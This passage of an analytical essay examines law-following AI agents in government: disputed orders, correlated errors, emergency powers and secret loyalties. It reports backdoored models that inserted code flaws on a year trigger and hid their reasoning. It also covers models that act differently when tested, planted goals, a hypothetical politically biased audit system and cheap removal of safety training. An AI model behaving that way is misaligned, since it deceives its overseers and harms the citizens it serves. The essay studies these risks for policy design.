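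For a disputed order, imagine a country whose tax agency tells its agent to buy phone location records in order to find people who owe money. One regional appeals court has held that the agency needs a warrant, another has held that it doesn't, and the supreme court has not ruled. An agent that follows the courts with authority over each region might reason like this:

| Where the taxpayer lives | Regional court's ruling | Estimated chance that buying without a warrant is illegal | Decision |
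|---|---|---|---|
| North | Warrant needed | 97% | Refuse |
| South | No warrant needed | 4% | Buy |
| Elsewhere | None | 50% | Refer |

An agent that instead predicts the supreme court's eventual ruling will refer all three cases if it thinks the odds are even. An agent that relies on its own reading of the constitution might buy the records everywhere or nowhere. All three agents are trying to follow the law, so a legislature that required "law-following" without choosing a method would leave the outcome to the developer.

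The lawyer who receives the referral may work for the same government that gave the order. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If agents must accept these opinions, a compliant lawyer can authorize an order the agent had refused, but if agents may reject them, a machine can overrule an elected president on what the law means. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think a law-following requirement can be reconciled with the president's authority, but they want the argument to be "airtight" before it reaches the Supreme Court. The May 2026 agenda includes the question of whether the Office of Legal Counsel needs reform to prevent biased opinions from authorizing harmful uses of AI.

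### Mistakes and emergencies

Replacing many officials with one model changes how legal mistakes spread. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers each have a 2% chance of misreading a new benefits law. About 20 of them will get it wrong, and the differences between their decisions may alert a tribunal. If one model with the same chance of error decides every case, there is a 2% chance that it will misapply the law to the whole country. The average number of errors is the same, but there will be no inconsistent decisions to alert a tribunal.

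O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in the courts, because a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

If illegal orders are rare, even an accurate agent will refuse mostly legal ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million orders are illegal and an agent judges 99% of all orders correctly. More than nine in ten of its refusals will be mistaken. Referring doubtful cases to lawyers would correct many of these mistakes, but the lawyers would have thousands of cases to read. The article concedes that the most significant objection to testing agents before deployment may be that it would slow the government's adoption of AI. It expresses optimism that careful design can answer this objection, but leaves that design to future research.

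Emergency powers are harder to handle, because a declaration can make an act lawful immediately. The 2026 agenda predicts that presidents will rely on such powers more as AI speeds up security threats. Suppose a statute lets the police detain people without charge for 48 hours when an armed attack is "imminent". An AI agent working for the police can check that the president has signed a declaration and that 48 hours have not passed. It probably can't check whether an attack is imminent, since the evidence is secret. Predicting a court's ruling may not help, because many limits on the executive never come before a court. If the agent takes the president's word, the imminence requirement stops being a limit whenever she declares an emergency, but if it demands proof, it may block the response to a real attack.

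A legislature could ease this problem by listing acts that no emergency permits, such as killing a political opponent. The problem would remain for acts like detention, which is sometimes justified and sometimes the first step of a coup.

### Unjust laws and lawful harm

A ruler with enough votes can change the law instead of breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law, though imperfect, is the most legitimate single source of values in a republic. In the United States, two chambers chosen by different electorates must approve a bill, and courts can strike down a statute that violates the constitution. By comparison, a few employees at a company choose the values trained into a model. Requiring a would-be autocrat to legislate also forces him to act in public, where opponents can organise.

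This reply depends on the state being a republic. According to the article itself, law-following agents in an autocracy may promote "rule by law", in which the government uses the law to repress people. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how this could happen even in a state with courts. AI agents might detect and punish every minor offence, which would make civil disobedience impossible and could silence people before they could challenge a law.

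The proposal requires an agent to refuse to break the law, but not to enforce every law against citizens. But a statute can order officials to report dissidents. A human clerk might lose a file, while an agent that followed the statute would report every dissident. Kolt also points out that AI systems are beginning to write and interpret law, so agents may shape the rules meant to restrain them.

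Agents can also do harm without breaking any law. Kolt worries about huge numbers of rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. Suppose the law lets a benefits office ask claimants for any relevant document. An agent told to cut spending sends six separate lawful requests, and each time 5% of the remaining eligible claimants fail to reply and lose their benefit. By the end, about 26% have lost it. A court might eventually find the pattern unlawful, but even a law-following agent that might have refused to run Robodebt would have had little reason to refuse any single request.

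O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obeying the law will not always be enough, and they want institutions that find loopholes and close them quickly. They say little about disputes over lawful uses, like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### A law-abiding system can serve somebody else

Many decisions have several lawful answers, and a system can favour someone when choosing among them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary that draws on a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes three ways a model might do this. The model might have a systematic ideological bias, a *backdoor* (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave under a particular condition), or a *secret loyalty*, which leads it to advance someone's interests whenever it can.

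Testing may not reveal any of these. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another test, auditors with access to a model's training data and *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, found a goal that researchers had planted in it, but auditors who could only ask the model questions did not. Kolt adds that models often recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good score for legal compliance is weaker evidence than it looks.

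A secretly loyal system can also break the law too slightly for anyone to notice. Suppose a tax agency's system picks 500 people to audit each year from a pool in which 20% have donated to the opposition. Fair selection would include 100 donors on average. A system loyal to the president picks 115, which is unconstitutional if it chose them for their politics. But a fair draw would include 115 or more about one year in twenty, so one year's total wouldn't prove bias. After ten years, the excess would reach 150 donors, which would be almost impossible to explain by chance, but the president would probably have left office by then.

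The Foundation is most worried about a conflict of interest. In the United States, the bodies that test models for government use belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president. AI companies also depend on the executive for contracts and chip export licences, so they may adjust their models to please it without being ordered to. The Foundation wants Congress to give testing powers to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new independent body. This would help, but members of Congress have party loyalties too, so the evaluator should publish as much of its method as secrecy allows.

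A system that faithfully serves its official principal can be just as dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "bad principal problem". If the principal intends to misuse a system, aligning it better with that principal increases the harm, because the system becomes more useful for the misuse and less likely to cause an accident that would deter the principal. The paper's main example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Dissidents would be safer if the government's system often misinterpreted its instructions than if it always interpreted those instructions correctly.

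Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful systems away from malicious actors by restricting access to large computing clusters, protecting model weights and punishing misuse. These measures may work against a criminal gang, but a government must carry out most of them, so they offer little protection when the malicious actor is the government itself.

Law-following design partly answers that case, since it lets a loyal agent refuse its own principal. But a government that holds the weights may be able to train the refusal away. Guest and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which removing most of a language model's safety training cost only hundreds of dollars. An agent that refused illegal orders when tested might therefore obey them two months later. An evaluator would have to check the version in use, and someone outside the executive would need the power to shut it down.

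### Norms for a role

Law sets a minimum standard of conduct, but an agent also needs a standard for doing its job well. The tax planners and vote-trained mechanisms supplied one by combining people's preferences into a score. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong target. They would align each system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects.

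They argue that a preference often settles a narrower question than the one a designer cares about. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. This shows that they would enjoy it, but not that the model should ignore authors' rights. Or suppose 90 citizens would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from reading their neighbours' tax returns, and 10 would each lose 5. The sum is +40, so a system that maximises it will publish the returns. A confidentiality norm forbids publishing them, however many people are curious.

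Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could maximise a whole society's preferences. A central planner would have to infer what everyone wants and coordinate production to match, which is too complex to compute. No developer has much incentive to build a perfectly impartial planner, and a developer that claimed to have built one would hold enormous power. Aligning an AI with norms is easier, because people who want different things can still agree that a tax office must keep secrets. Developers already train models on norms to some extent. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and these judgments reflect their view of a good assistant more than what they want for themselves.

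Most of the paper's detail is about personal assistants, which should admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person and refuse to harm others. A ministry's adviser would need different norms, and negotiating them would again raise the question of whose interests count. A benefit claimant, unlike the ministry and its software supplier, can't walk away from a bad agreement, so a bargain among "stakeholders" may favour those who need it least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive. An agreed norm is therefore easier to defend if the people with the least bargaining power had a real chance to reject it.

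In the trade ministry example, the law might bar ministers from ratifying the treaty without parliament's consent, or require them to consult the mill workers first. Role norms could require the adviser to report the forecast for the two towns as well as the national total, to say how uncertain both are, and to include options that ministers dislike. These rules would have made the ministry's original instruction, to maximise income, much less dangerous.

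The ministry could still lawfully sign, with or without compensating the towns, or refuse, and an honest adviser could present all three options. If ministers want it to recommend one, they have to tell it how much a job in the mill towns is worth compared with cheaper shirts for everyone else.
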